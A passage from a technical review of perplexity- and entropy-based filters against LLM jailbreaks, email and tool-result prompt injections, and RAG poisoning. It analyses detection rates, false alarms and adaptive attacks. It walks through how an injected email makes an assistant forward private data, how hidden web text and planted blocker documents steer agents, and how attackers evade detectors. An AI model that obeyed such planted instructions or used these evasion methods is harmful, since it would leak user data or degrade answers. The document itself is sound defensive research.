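| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

The F1 score gives precision and recall equal weight:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP)

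When half the prompts are attacks, a filter that flags everything has an F1 score of 0.67, which is also what whole-prompt perplexity scored on every model. The useful range therefore starts at 0.67 rather than zero. CPD Online's F1 score had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.11 across test portions. Its lead of 0.08 on Llama 2 7B is fairly convincing, but its lead of 0.03 on Vicuna 13B could be chance.

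The thresholds that maximize F1 allow many false alarms. On Llama 2 7B, 79.6% of the prompts that triggered an alarm were attacks, and the F1 score was 0.82. These figures imply that CPD Online caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of benign prompts. If one prompt in 100 were an attack, only about 4% of alarms would be correct.

An appendix gives false-positive rates directly for a smaller test with 724 attacks and just under 800 benign prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also drew benign prompts for this test with perplexities two or three times those of the fluent attacks. They reset the thresholds for each version of the test, so the figures do not show how a fixed threshold would perform when traffic changes.

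| Target perplexity of benign prompts | CPD Online, attacks caught | CPD Online, benign prompts flagged | 15-token windows, attacks caught | 15-token windows, benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as fluent attacks | 84% | 29% | 82% | 37% |
| Twice as high | 83% | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Three times as high | 84% | 18% | 100% | 99% |

Surprisingly, CPD Online raised fewer false alarms when the benign prompts were harder to predict. Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute this to the entropy of benign text staying steady even when its perplexity is high. Prompt length might also contribute. Alon and Kamfonas found that most ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were very short, and W has few tokens over which to grow in a short prompt.

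### Where the alarm goes off

Like the token-labelling method of Hu and colleagues, CPD Online can show an operator which passage caused an alarm. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report that 79.6% of the prompts that triggered CPD Online on Llama 2 7B had their alarm inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed filters. The other 20.4% were benign prompts, which have no suffix, so the alarm fell inside the suffix in every attack that CPD Online caught. Leaving out benign prompts raises the windowed filters' figures to between 31% and 76%. Many of their other alarms came from windows that covered the end of the request and the start of the suffix.

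CPD Online's perfect record on this measure is partly due to its high threshold. If the harmful request has about 15 tokens, as is typical of AdvBench, it would need an average Z of nearly 3 to reach 43.9 on its own. An alarm before the suffix was therefore very unlikely, even if the detector is poor at finding the boundary. Measuring the distance between the estimated and true start of the suffix would be a stricter test.

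The delay before the alarm matters less for a prompt filter than in some other uses of CUSUM. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) evaluates output monitors by how many tokens pass between the start of a false passage and the alarm, since a user may already be reading the answer. A prompt filter can wait until the model has read the whole prompt, but it misses the suffix if the suffix ends before W reaches the threshold.

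### Entropy or surprisal

CPD Online differs from a windowed perplexity filter by using entropy instead of surprisal and by accumulating deviations instead of averaging over windows. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the two changes separately on Llama 2 7B, using windows one token long.

| Method | F1 with surprisal | F1 with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.874 | 0.818 |
| One-token window | 0.734 | 0.699 |

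Accumulation raised the F1 score by 0.14 with surprisal and 0.12 with entropy. Switching from surprisal to entropy lowered the score with either method. CUSUM on surprisal also had the higher AUROC, at 0.918 against 0.878. At least on this model, the improvement comes from accumulation, and using entropy makes the detector worse.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues write that they kept entropy because it allows a baseline from the system prompt and surprisal doesn't. This is not fully convincing, because the system prompt's tokens have surprisals too, and a program could take their median and MAD in the same way. Such a baseline might be less stable, since well-predicted tokens have surprisals near zero, but surprisal's better score seems to make it worth trying.

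Surprisal works well here even though whole-prompt perplexity, which is based on mean surprisal, did no better than chance. One difference is that perplexity divides by length and CUSUM does not. If Z averages 0.5, W grows by about 10 over 20 tokens and by about 50 over 100. The benign prompts matched the attacks in perplexity but not in length, so if the attacks were longer on average, length could explain part of CPD Online's advantage. Comparing it with a filter that only counts tokens would help settle this.

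### Slack and the baseline

In its standard form, CUSUM adds up evidence that the data have changed from one known distribution to another. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this form to find where a model's reasoning becomes confident. Each step contributes

log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

where f₀(x) is the probability density of the observation before the change and f₁(x) its density afterwards. If both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean rises from 0 to δ, the contribution works out as δ·(Z − δ/2). The natural slack is therefore half the rise that the operator wants to detect. Setting k = 0 suits only very small rises, and it leaves nothing to pull W back down when benign text sits exactly at the baseline.

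Long benign prompts can then trigger false alarms. If their Z values were independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, W would reach 43.9 in about 9% of 500-token prompts and more than 60% of 2,000-token prompts. Real entropies are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how the risk grows with length.

An error in the baseline adds up in the same way. A median estimated from 30 independent, normally distributed values has a standard error of about 0.23 standard deviations. If μ is too low by that amount, every Z in the user's message is about 0.23 too high, and over 200 tokens this error alone adds up to about 46, which is above the threshold. A short system prompt gives the operator few tokens to estimate from, and an operator who rewrites the system prompt will probably have to choose a new threshold.

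Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that a positive slack hurt performance, although this theory suggests it should help. With k = 0.5, CPD Online's F1 score fell on every model, and on the two Vicuna models it fell below that of the best windowed filter. A slack of −0.5, which adds half a unit to W at every token, gave the highest scores on every model, from 0.81 to 0.86. This may be because benign prompts usually have lower entropy than the system prompt, so W can return to zero even with a negative slack. It may also be that raising W with prompt length helped on this test set. Because a negative slack falls outside the classical method, they present it only as a variant.

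For a given rate of false alarms, CUSUM minimizes the worst-case delay in detecting a change, provided that the observations are independent and the probability ratio is correct. CPD Online meets neither condition, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not claim that it is optimal.

### Attacks absent from the tuning data

In the main results, the data used to set the threshold included all five attack families. An operator will often face attacks from a program that nobody has seen before. To imitate this, Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out one family at a time, set the threshold on the others, and tested it on the missing family and benign prompts. They did this with pools of three, four and five families.

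| Families in the pool | CPD Online, k = 0 (F1) | CPD Online, k = −0.5 (F1) | Best windowed filter (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

At k = 0, CPD Online's advantage disappeared. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's conclusion that held-out families show the same trend as the main results is true only for k = −0.5, where the lead is still small compared with the variation between tests. The comparison somewhat favours the windowed filter, because they chose its best window separately for each model and held-out family.

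Much of the drop from the earlier F1 scores comes from the mix of prompts. With 200 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts, a detector that still catches 84% of attacks and flags 22% of benign prompts has an F1 score of only about 0.57. CPD Online's AUROC, which does not depend on the mix, stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, so CPD Online still ranked most unfamiliar attacks above most benign prompts. At least part of the remaining loss therefore probably came from thresholds that did not suit the new family.

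CPD Online had an F1 score of 0.98 and SPD 0.90 in a side comparison on data from SPD's designers. SPD is a detector that learns from labelled examples and, like CPD Online, needs only one pass through the model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues treat this result as supporting evidence because they did not run SPD on their main test set.

### Screening prompts for a guard model

A high false-positive rate does less harm if an alarm only triggers a second check. Llama Guard judges whether a prompt is unsafe, but it requires running a second language model, which took about half a second per prompt in these tests. CPD Online adds little work because it reuses probabilities that the main model already computes. An operator can therefore run CPD Online on every prompt and send only those with high scores to Llama Guard.

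Alshaalan and Rodrigues simulated this arrangement with 17,297 prompts, of which 724, or 4.2%, were attacks. They counted prompts that didn't reach Llama Guard as benign.

| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | F1 | Guard calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 alone | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | – |
| With CPD Online as gate | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| With five-token windows as gate | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 18.2% |
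| Llama Guard 2 alone | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | – |
| With CPD Online as gate | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |
| With ten-token windows as gate | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 13.5% |

With Llama Guard 1, the gate saved 7,301 calls, or a little over an hour of computing at 0.55 seconds per call. These figures come from the thresholds that saved the most calls while matching the best F1 score to two decimal places. At the thresholds with the highest unrounded F1 scores, the savings were 22.3% for Llama Guard 1 and 16.7% for Llama Guard 2, which is why the abstract gives a range of 17% to 22%.

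A gate of this kind can only remove alarms, so it can raise precision but not recall. With Llama Guard 1, recall fell from 0.85 to 0.82, so roughly 20 more of the 724 attacks got through. The F1 score doesn't reveal this loss because it rose slightly as precision improved. An operator might accept the loss to avoid two-fifths of the calls.

In a summary for general readers, Alshaalan and Rodrigues describe the test stream as "realistic traffic". Its benign prompts came from collections of questions and instructions and were sampled with a target perplexity three times that of the fluent attacks, which put the perplexity gates at a disadvantage. The 4.2% share of attacks reflects estimates that 3% to 10% of logged user inputs are toxic or unsafe, but optimized suffixes probably make up a small part of those inputs.

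The simulation also leaves out harmful prompts without a suffix. Alshaalan and Rodrigues say the entropy of a plain harmful request resembles that of a benign one, so the gate would often not send it to Llama Guard. The main model may refuse a plain request anyway. A reworded jailbreak is more worrying because it may get past both the gate and the main model in cases where Llama Guard would have caught it.

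### Text from other sources

CPD Online needs the model's token probabilities. Operators who run the model themselves have these, but many commercial services do not provide them. It also needs a sample of benign prompts to set the threshold, and a new sample if the traffic changes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it only on suffixes added to a user's message. They leave attacks at the start of a message, and instructions hidden in retrieved documents or tool results, to future work.

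Accumulation might help detect hidden instructions that an attacker spreads over several items an agent reads. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) tested this with a CUSUM of a trained detector's scores instead of entropies. The detector scored each message or tool result from 0 to 1, and an item needed 0.50 to set off an alarm by itself. The CUSUM subtracted a slack of about 0.43, the median score of benign items, from each score. Four planted instructions that scored 0.47 each would thus add up to 0.16, while four that scored 0.42 each would add nothing.

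In one scenario, the planted instructions told the agent to copy a code repository to the attacker. They raised the running total more than harmless insertions did, with an AUROC of 0.71, but the rise in the highest single score did not separate the two groups. This comparison had only four attacks and six benign cases. Across a broader set of actions, the AUROC fell to 0.17 because the detector gave attacks and harmless actions nearly the same scores, around 0.42, and no choice of slack fixed this. Corll concludes that accumulating scores can amplify a weak signal but can't create one.

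The same limit applies to conversations. *SafeDream* (2026) uses CUSUM to add up risk scores over successive turns, since an attack may become apparent only gradually. This helps only if the scores rise before the harm is done. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, a different kind of monitor followed conversations in which the attacker split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. It raised no alarm in 88% of 2,526 successful jailbreaks, often because the request looked dangerous only after the model had complied.

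### Attackers who know about the detector

None of the attacks in the CPD Online experiments were adapted to CPD Online itself. Some aimed for low perplexity and some targeted Llama Guard, but none tried to keep entropy close to the system prompt's, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge attackers may do. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on CPD Online or an independent test of it. Given Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attacks on other detectors that read a model's internal signals, there is little reason to assume that CPD Online would withstand one until it has been tested.

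An adaptive attack could use short suffixes, which are harder for CPD Online to catch because W depends on both the size and the duration of the rise in entropy. W keeps growing for as long as entropy stays high, while a windowed filter gains little once a suffix is long enough to fill a window. The ten-token suffixes that worked best for the attacker in Jain and colleagues' experiments would need an average Z of 4.4 to raise W from zero to 43.9. LatentBreak changes only a few words of the request, which leaves even less for CUSUM to accumulate. Running a windowed filter alongside CPD Online would catch some short, garbled suffixes but would also cause more false alarms.

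Keeping entropy low might still weaken the attacker's suffixes. If Alshaalan and Rodrigues are right that search programs benefit from having many plausible tokens at each position, a limit on entropy would leave those programs fewer choices. An experiment could measure the effect by penalizing W during the search and recording how often the attack still works, as Jain and colleagues did for perplexity.

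## Emails, web pages and tool results

The filters described so far score what a user types. Agents also read text that other people wrote, such as emails, web pages and tool results, any of which may contain instructions. Google DeepMind has tested a perplexity filter on emails that an agent retrieves, and researchers at the University of Illinois have tested one on tool results.

### How an email redirects an assistant

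*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* gives the example of a user who regularly asks an assistant to summarize and categorize unread emails. An attack on this user has five steps:

1. The attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction, known as a trigger.
2. The user asks for the usual summary.
3. The assistant calls a function that fetches recent emails, including the attacker's.
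4. The text of these emails enters the model's prompt, alongside the user's request and the earlier conversation.
5. If the trigger works, the model calls a second function and forwards the user's private emails to the attacker.

The attack depends on the fourth step. Current models don't reliably separate instructions that they should follow from data that they should only process.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve this, because sending an email is a normal part of an assistant's job. The trigger can therefore be a polite, ordinary sentence with no improbable wording.

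But injections are harder to write than jailbreaks in one respect. An injection has to produce one particular function call, with the right recipient and private data that the attacker has never seen, while many different answers would count as a successful jailbreak. In Google DeepMind's tests, the trigger had to make Gemini send out a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token from earlier in the conversation. The researchers scored each trigger on 500 invented conversations that weren't used to design it.

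The defender also has an advantage here that is missing with user prompts, because the software that fetches an email can mark exactly where the untrusted text begins and ends. A filter can then score the email alone, so the user's request and the earlier conversation can't dilute the score, though the rest of the email still can.

### A perplexity filter on retrieved emails

Google DeepMind first tested the filter on early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using triggers from three automated attacks. Beam Search starts with a plain request and appends random tokens, keeping those that make the desired function call more likely. It resembles GCG but needs only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients. In Actor Critic, one language model writes triggers and another suggests improvements. The third attack adapts TAP to function calls. Beam Search produces a readable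 instruction followed by gibberish, while the other two produce readable text throughout.

The filter computes the log-likelihood of the retrieved email, either as a whole or averaged over short windows. According to the written description, the system refuses to respond if the log-likelihood is above a threshold. This must mean the negative log-likelihood, because otherwise the filter would flag the most predictable emails.

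The table gives the results for Beam Search triggers.

| Model used to find the triggers | Model under attack | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.90 | 0.006 |

Google DeepMind also compared window sizes and found that 20 tokens worked best. With this window, the filter detected 81% of the triggers with no false positives and 90.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Detection was no higher at a false-positive rate of 1%.

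At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter detected none of the readable Actor Critic or TAP triggers on either model. A defence that takes meaning into account did much better. When asked whether its input contained a prompt injection, Gemini 1.5 Flash identified 65% of the Actor Critic triggers and 88% of the TAP triggers, with no false positives.

The detection rates for Beam Search seem to rest on very few triggers. The two rates for the 20-token window, 0.810 and 0.905, match 17 and 19 detections out of 21. The rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro appears elsewhere in the same document as 68.75%, which is 11 out of 16. If there were 21 triggers, a detection rate of 0.905 would be compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%.

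The false-positive rates are uncertain too. For the other defences, the benign set was 1,000 spam emails, but the third row's unrounded rate of 0.00562 can't come from a set of exactly 1,000. It would fit one false alarm among 178 emails. If the perplexity filter's benign emails were also spam, they may be a poor substitute for office mail. Spam may contain more odd spellings than a colleague's message, but it probably contains fewer server logs and code excerpts.

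### False alarms in an inbox

Suppose one email in 1,000 is hostile and the filter achieves the better of these measured rates, detecting 90.5% of hostile emails and wrongly flagging 0.5% of benign ones. Then 100,000 emails would include 100 hostile ones and 99,900 benign ones.

- Hostile emails flagged: 100 × 0.905 ≈ 90
- Benign emails flagged: 99,900 × 0.005 ≈ 500
- Precision: 90 / (90 + 500) ≈ 15%

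A user who receives 100 emails a day would therefore get a false alarm about every other day and a correct one about every eleven days. That might be acceptable if an alarm only makes the assistant ask before it sends anything. It would be less acceptable if each alarm hid an email from the assistant, because the user would then unknowingly get incomplete summaries.

To make half the alarms correct, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, or nine in 10,000 benign emails. The stricter threshold, with 81% detection and no observed false positives, might achieve this. A sample of 1,000 benign emails is too small to confirm it, because even if the filter flags none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the filter in the example would raise 81 correct alarms and about 300 false ones, a precision of 21%.

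The example also assumes that every hostile email contains a machine-searched string. If only one in ten does and the rest are readable, the filter catches about 9 of the 100 hostile emails and still flags 500 benign ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

### One trigger is enough

Google DeepMind repeated the test on Gemini 2.0 with a different task, in which the attacker shares a calendar event and tries to obtain the user's passport number. The researchers set the perplexity threshold to flag 1% of benign inputs. They ran a static test, with triggers optimized against an undefended model, and an adaptive test, with triggers optimized against the model and filter together.

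The table shows the highest success rate that any single trigger achieved. An attack counts as a success only if the defence fails to flag it. The last column gives the adaptive result for another defence, the user instruction classifier.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter, static | Perplexity filter, adaptive | User instruction classifier, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
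| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| TAP | 100.0% | 99.8% | 62.4% | 3.0% |

The filter made almost no difference to static Beam Search, the one attack it had detected well on Gemini 1.5. The models and tasks differ, but the two experiments also measure different things. The earlier detection rate is the share of triggers that the filter flags, whereas this table reports the best trigger that gets through. An attacker who has several triggers needs only one that passes. If each of 15 triggers has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

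1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79%

Once a trigger passes the filter, the attacker can send it to many people. A perplexity filter that scores only the email gives the same text the same score every time, so an unflagged trigger stays unflagged until the operator changes the threshold or the scoring model. This may also explain the lower static result for Actor Critic, if the filter flagged its strongest trigger and left the attacker with a weaker one.

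For Beam Search and TAP, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that the filter gives the search a poor signal, because a trigger that is blocked outright provides little information about how to improve it. An attacker who knows about the filter can still use the static triggers, so the figures to plan for are the higher of the two results for each attack, which are 75% for Actor Critic and nearly 100% for the other two.

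The user instruction classifier succeeded because it ignores the email. It is a language model that receives only the user's request and the agent's proposed action, and it checks whether the action is plausible. If the user asked for a summary and the agent is about to change a calendar event, the mismatch is obvious no matter how fluent the trigger is. However, if the user asks the assistant to forward work emails to another account, the classifier may miss an injection that changes the destination, because the action still looks plausible.

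Google later trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of such attacks. In the calendar task, the success rate of Beam Search fell from 98.6% to zero, but that of TAP fell only from 100% to 94.6%. Training therefore stopped the attacks that a perplexity filter is designed to catch but left most of those it can't catch, so the filter is less useful for a model trained this way.

One simple attack made random changes to the spelling and capitalization of a plain instruction and kept the changes that helped. On conversations held back for validation, its success rate against Gemini 2.0 rose from 4% to 32%. Misspelled text usually has higher perplexity, so a filter might catch some of these attacks, but it would also have to let through ordinary mail with misspellings. The experiment didn't include a filter.

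### Tool results and an adaptive attacker

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences, including a perplexity filter. The tests used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool returns text, such as an email or a review, containing a planted instruction. Half of the instructions were to do something harmful directly, such as make a payment, and the other half were to look up private data and send it to the attacker.

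The tests used two agents, one built on Vicuna 7B and the other on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each agent's model also computed the perplexity of the whole tool result. The attacker had full access to the agent and the filter.

The filter was tested against three kinds of attack: the planted instruction alone, the instruction with a static GCG string added, and the instruction with a string from an adaptive search using AutoDAN, which builds readable text token by token.

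| Text in the tool result | Flagged by the filter | Attack success, Vicuna | Attack success, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0% | 56% | 9% |
| With static GCG string | 65% | 24% | 22% |
| With adaptive string | 1% | 76% | 61% |

The first row shows zero because Zhan and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any tool result that contained a plain instruction. The filter therefore let all of those results through, and the plain instructions succeeded exactly as often as they would have without it. With this threshold, as with those that Jain and colleagues took from AdvBench, the filter tests only for garbled strings.

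With the filter running on Vicuna, attacks that added the GCG string succeeded less often than the instruction alone, while those that added the adaptive string succeeded more often. On Llama 3, which rarely followed a plain instruction, the adaptive string raised the success rate almost sevenfold, and the filter flagged only one case in 100. Finding each string took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

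Perplexity filtering failed more badly here than in the experiments on user prompts, where fluent suffixes lost much of their effect. This may be partly because Jain and colleagues added a perplexity term to GCG, while AutoDAN was designed to produce fluent text. The filter also scored the whole text at once, which was much easier to evade than scoring short windows in Jain and colleagues' tests. Averaging over the whole tool result may also explain why the filter missed about a third of the static GCG strings. Zhan and colleagues didn't test windowed perplexity, so it's unclear how much it would have slowed the attacker.

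They didn't measure false positives on ordinary tool results either. One tool might return a paragraph of prose and another a table of product codes, so a threshold that suits the simulated results in InjecAgent might flag a large share of real ones.

The trained detector in the same comparison flagged 61% of the plain instructions, which were not disguised, while the perplexity filter flagged none. An adaptive attack reduced the trained detector's rate to 1% on Vicuna and 10% on Llama 3.

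The search optimized each string to trigger the agent's first action, so it did little to help with the second step of the data-stealing attacks. Longer inputs also seemed to make the search harder. In an extra test on 16 AgentDojo cases, run without the perplexity filter, the text was nearly four times as long on average. Adaptive strings still raised the success rates there, but the rates stayed lower than on InjecAgent.

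### The gap between static and adaptive tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader set of adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The results show how misleading static tests can be, but they don't measure how well a perplexity or entropy filter would resist such attacks, because none of the 12 defences is a filter of that kind.

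In the original evaluations of most of the defences, attack success rates were near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. As few as 1% of AgentDojo's static attacks had succeeded against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, two methods that rely on extra wording in the prompt, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

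The defenses in this study most similar to a perplexity filter are four trained detectors, which score a text and block it if the score is too high. The adaptive search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. In each round of the search, a language model received earlier attempts, the detector's score for each and the agent's response, then proposed new triggers.

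A perplexity filter would probably be an easier target for this kind of search. An attacker can try to lower its score too, and anyone can compute that score if the scoring model is public. The search also starts from fluent text, because a language model writes the candidates. Many of the successful triggers looked like routine office procedure, such as a company policy that made the harmful step a required part of the user's task. Such text should not score high on perplexity. Nasr and colleagues note that even the trained detectors couldn't flag such triggers without many more false alarms on harmless text.

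MELON, another of the defences, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent tries to take the same actions again. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no information about it and 95% with a full description. Keeping a filter's design secret would therefore probably help only a little.

Nasr and colleagues also organized a competition in which more than 500 people wrote injections by hand. Together, the participants succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of the scenarios. The scoring rewarded short triggers, which would give a method such as CPD Online few tokens to accumulate evidence from.

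These experiments assume an attacker with ample computing power because they were designed to test whether a defence can be beaten at all. They don't measure how much more computing power a defence forces an attacker to use, which was Jain and colleagues' main argument for perplexity limits. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers. A perplexity filter can do this only if those attackers send garbled text.

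### Injections on the live web

Evidence from 2026 suggests that most of them don't. As agents began to browse, web pages became "an untrusted input vector" (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*). In April, Google published a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that grows by 2 to 3 billion pages a month (Help Net Security, *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*). The researchers looked for known injection phrases, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives (SecurityWeek).

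Most of the prompt injections described by the researchers quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* were simple. The website authors seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks, and didn't use the advanced methods from recent research. A few pages contained commands for AI assistants to delete all the files on their users' computers, which the researchers considered unlikely to work. The number of injections they classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

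Researchers at the security company Forcepoint published evidence of real attacks in the same week. Help Net Security describes the technique as hiding more or less covert instructions inside ordinary web pages. For instance, a page's author can give the text the same colour as the background, so that human visitors don't see it but a program that extracts the page's text still reads it. This kind of hiding doesn't affect perplexity, because the extracted instruction is a normal sentence among other normal sentences. Checking for text that is in the page's code but invisible on the screen addresses the deception more directly.

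However, a search for known phrases finds plainly worded injections and would miss garbled strings or unfamiliar wording. Google also left social media for a separate study, and a web archive contains no private email. The results show that plain injections are common among those people have found, but they can't establish how rare machine-optimized strings are.

Many pages that matched Google's search were research papers, educational blog posts and security articles that quoted injections to explain them. A perplexity filter would be unlikely to flag either these false positives or the real injections, since both contain the same fluent sentences. Telling them apart requires judging whether the text is addressed to an agent or discusses such attacks with a reader.

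The base-rate problem is much worse on the web than in an inbox because the web is so much larger. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would flag 10 to 15 million harmless pages in one month of Common Crawl. A single agent reads far fewer pages, but the share that are hostile may be just as small.

### A filter without a language model

ZeroClaw, a runtime for AI agents, includes a filter that uses a much simpler statistic and is off by default. According to the project's official repository, the filter computes perplexity over the last 72 characters of a text from character-class bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring characters labelled by type, such as letter, digit or punctuation mark. It therefore measures how unusual the sequence of character types is, regardless of which letters or words appear.

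This takes little compute because it needs only a small table of probabilities instead of a language model. The example below uses invented data to show what such a statistic can detect.

| From one character to the next | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to letter | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Letter to space | 0.15 | 2.74 |
| Space to letter | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Letter to digit | 0.01 | 6.64 |
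| Digit to letter | 0.05 | 4.32 |

The phrase "send them" has eight pairs of neighbouring characters. Six go from letter to letter, one from letter to space and one from space to letter. Their mean surprisal is 0.60 bits, which gives a perplexity of about 1.5. The meaningless "xqzv kjwp" has the same pattern of letters and spaces, so it has the same scores. A string that alternates between letters and digits, such as "a7b2c9d4e", has a perplexity of about 45.

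A filter based on a table of character classes can detect the dense mixture of letters, digits and symbols in some strings found by automated search, but not a jumble of whole words. In Google DeepMind's published example of a Beam Search trigger, the appended string begins with ten words or word fragments from several languages and ends with short numbers and scraps of letters. A language model would assign a low probability to nearly all of it. The character-class filter would rate only the last part as unusual, and that part takes up about a third of a 72-character window.

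Harmless text can score higher than an attack on this measure. Many automatic emails end with an order number, a tracking code or a long web address, all of which mix letters, digits and symbols. A threshold low enough to catch the Beam Search example might flag many of these emails.

The filter scores only the last 72 characters of the text. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 18 tokens, close to the 20-token window that worked best on Gemini 1.5. Because the filter scores a single window, a long email has no more chances to trigger a false alarm than a short one. Checking the end also suits adversarial suffixes in user prompts, which come last by definition. But emails often end with a signature or a legal notice, and if that runs to 72 characters, the filter misses any string planted before it. An attacker could therefore evade the filter without knowing about ZeroClaw.

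## Documents retrieved from a knowledge base

Many agents look things up before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an embedding model turns every document in a collection into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the system converts it in the same way, finds the documents, often five, whose numbers are closest, and puts them into the language model's prompt along with the question. The prompt contains nothing else from the collection, which may hold millions of documents.

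An attacker who can add a document therefore only needs it to rank among the top few for one question and then influence the model. Ranking is the harder part if the text has nothing to do with the question. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested unrelated malicious instructions on 11 standard collections, and ordinary questions never retrieved them. Copying the question into the planted text helped only modestly. An automated search for a short opening string, sometimes only ten tokens long, made retrieval nearly certain for as little as $0.21 per question. The search selects for similarity to the question, not readability, so these openings are probably garbled, and a windowed filter might detect them.

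### Blocker documents

Perplexity filters work best against planted documents that consist mostly of gibberish. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) studies blocker documents, which make a system decline to answer a question it would otherwise have answered. A business owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary.

The main attack put the question at the start of the document, which was enough to get the document retrieved more than 97% of the time. The next 50 tokens came from an automated search that tried random replacements and kept those that brought the system's reply closer to a refusal. A single blocker document stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the model, the document collection and the kind of refusal.

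Shafran and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to compute the perplexity of about 680 blockers and 250 clean documents retrieved for the same questions. Mean perplexity was 290.64 for the blockers and 15.93 for the clean documents. Shafran and colleagues call the perplexity filter effective and report its AUROC as 0.05.

Blockers have a higher mean perplexity than clean documents, yet an AUROC of 0.05 would normally mean that attacks almost always score lower. The calculation must have treated low perplexity as the sign of an attack, or clean documents as the ones to detect. With the direction corrected, the AUROC is 0.95, so a blocker scores higher than a clean document in 19 of 20 pairs. Because 1% of the 250 clean documents is only two or three documents, the sample is too small to establish how many blockers the filter would catch at a very low false-positive rate.

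The same study also tested two kinds of blocker with ordinary perplexity. One was a plain instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse. It worked on up to 90% of questions, but on at most 10% when the model had been trained with SecAlign, which teaches models to ignore instructions in retrieved text. The other was a passage in which GPT-4 suggested that the answer was unknown or disputed. Most of these passages contained no instructions. This kind of blocker worked on between 1% and 53% of questions, and in most settings it did worse than the gibberish. An attacker who wanted to avoid both a perplexity filter and a defence against instructions therefore had to use a weaker attack.

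### Planted text that reads better than the original

That disadvantage seems to have shrunk by 2026. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* describes an attack called DEJA, which is designed to produce vague answers instead of refusals. A language model writes a passage that discusses the question but claims, for instance, that the sources conflict. Another model rates how useful the resulting answer is, and the attack revises the passage until the answer sounds cooperative but doesn't resolve the question.

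One planted document made 80% to 98% of answers vague across three open models and three sets of questions. Before the attack, the system had answered all of these questions well. The prompt had room for an extra document, so the planted one didn't push out any of the five genuine ones.

The three sets were Natural Questions (general facts), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several documents), and FiQA (financial advice). Llama 2 7B again served as the reference model.

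| Question set | Mean perplexity, clean | Mean perplexity, planted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

In the first two rows, the means look inconsistent with the pairwise comparisons. On Natural Questions, the planted texts have a much lower mean than the clean texts, yet they score higher in slightly more than half of all pairs. On HotpotQA, the means are nearly equal, but the planted text scores higher in three out of four pairs.

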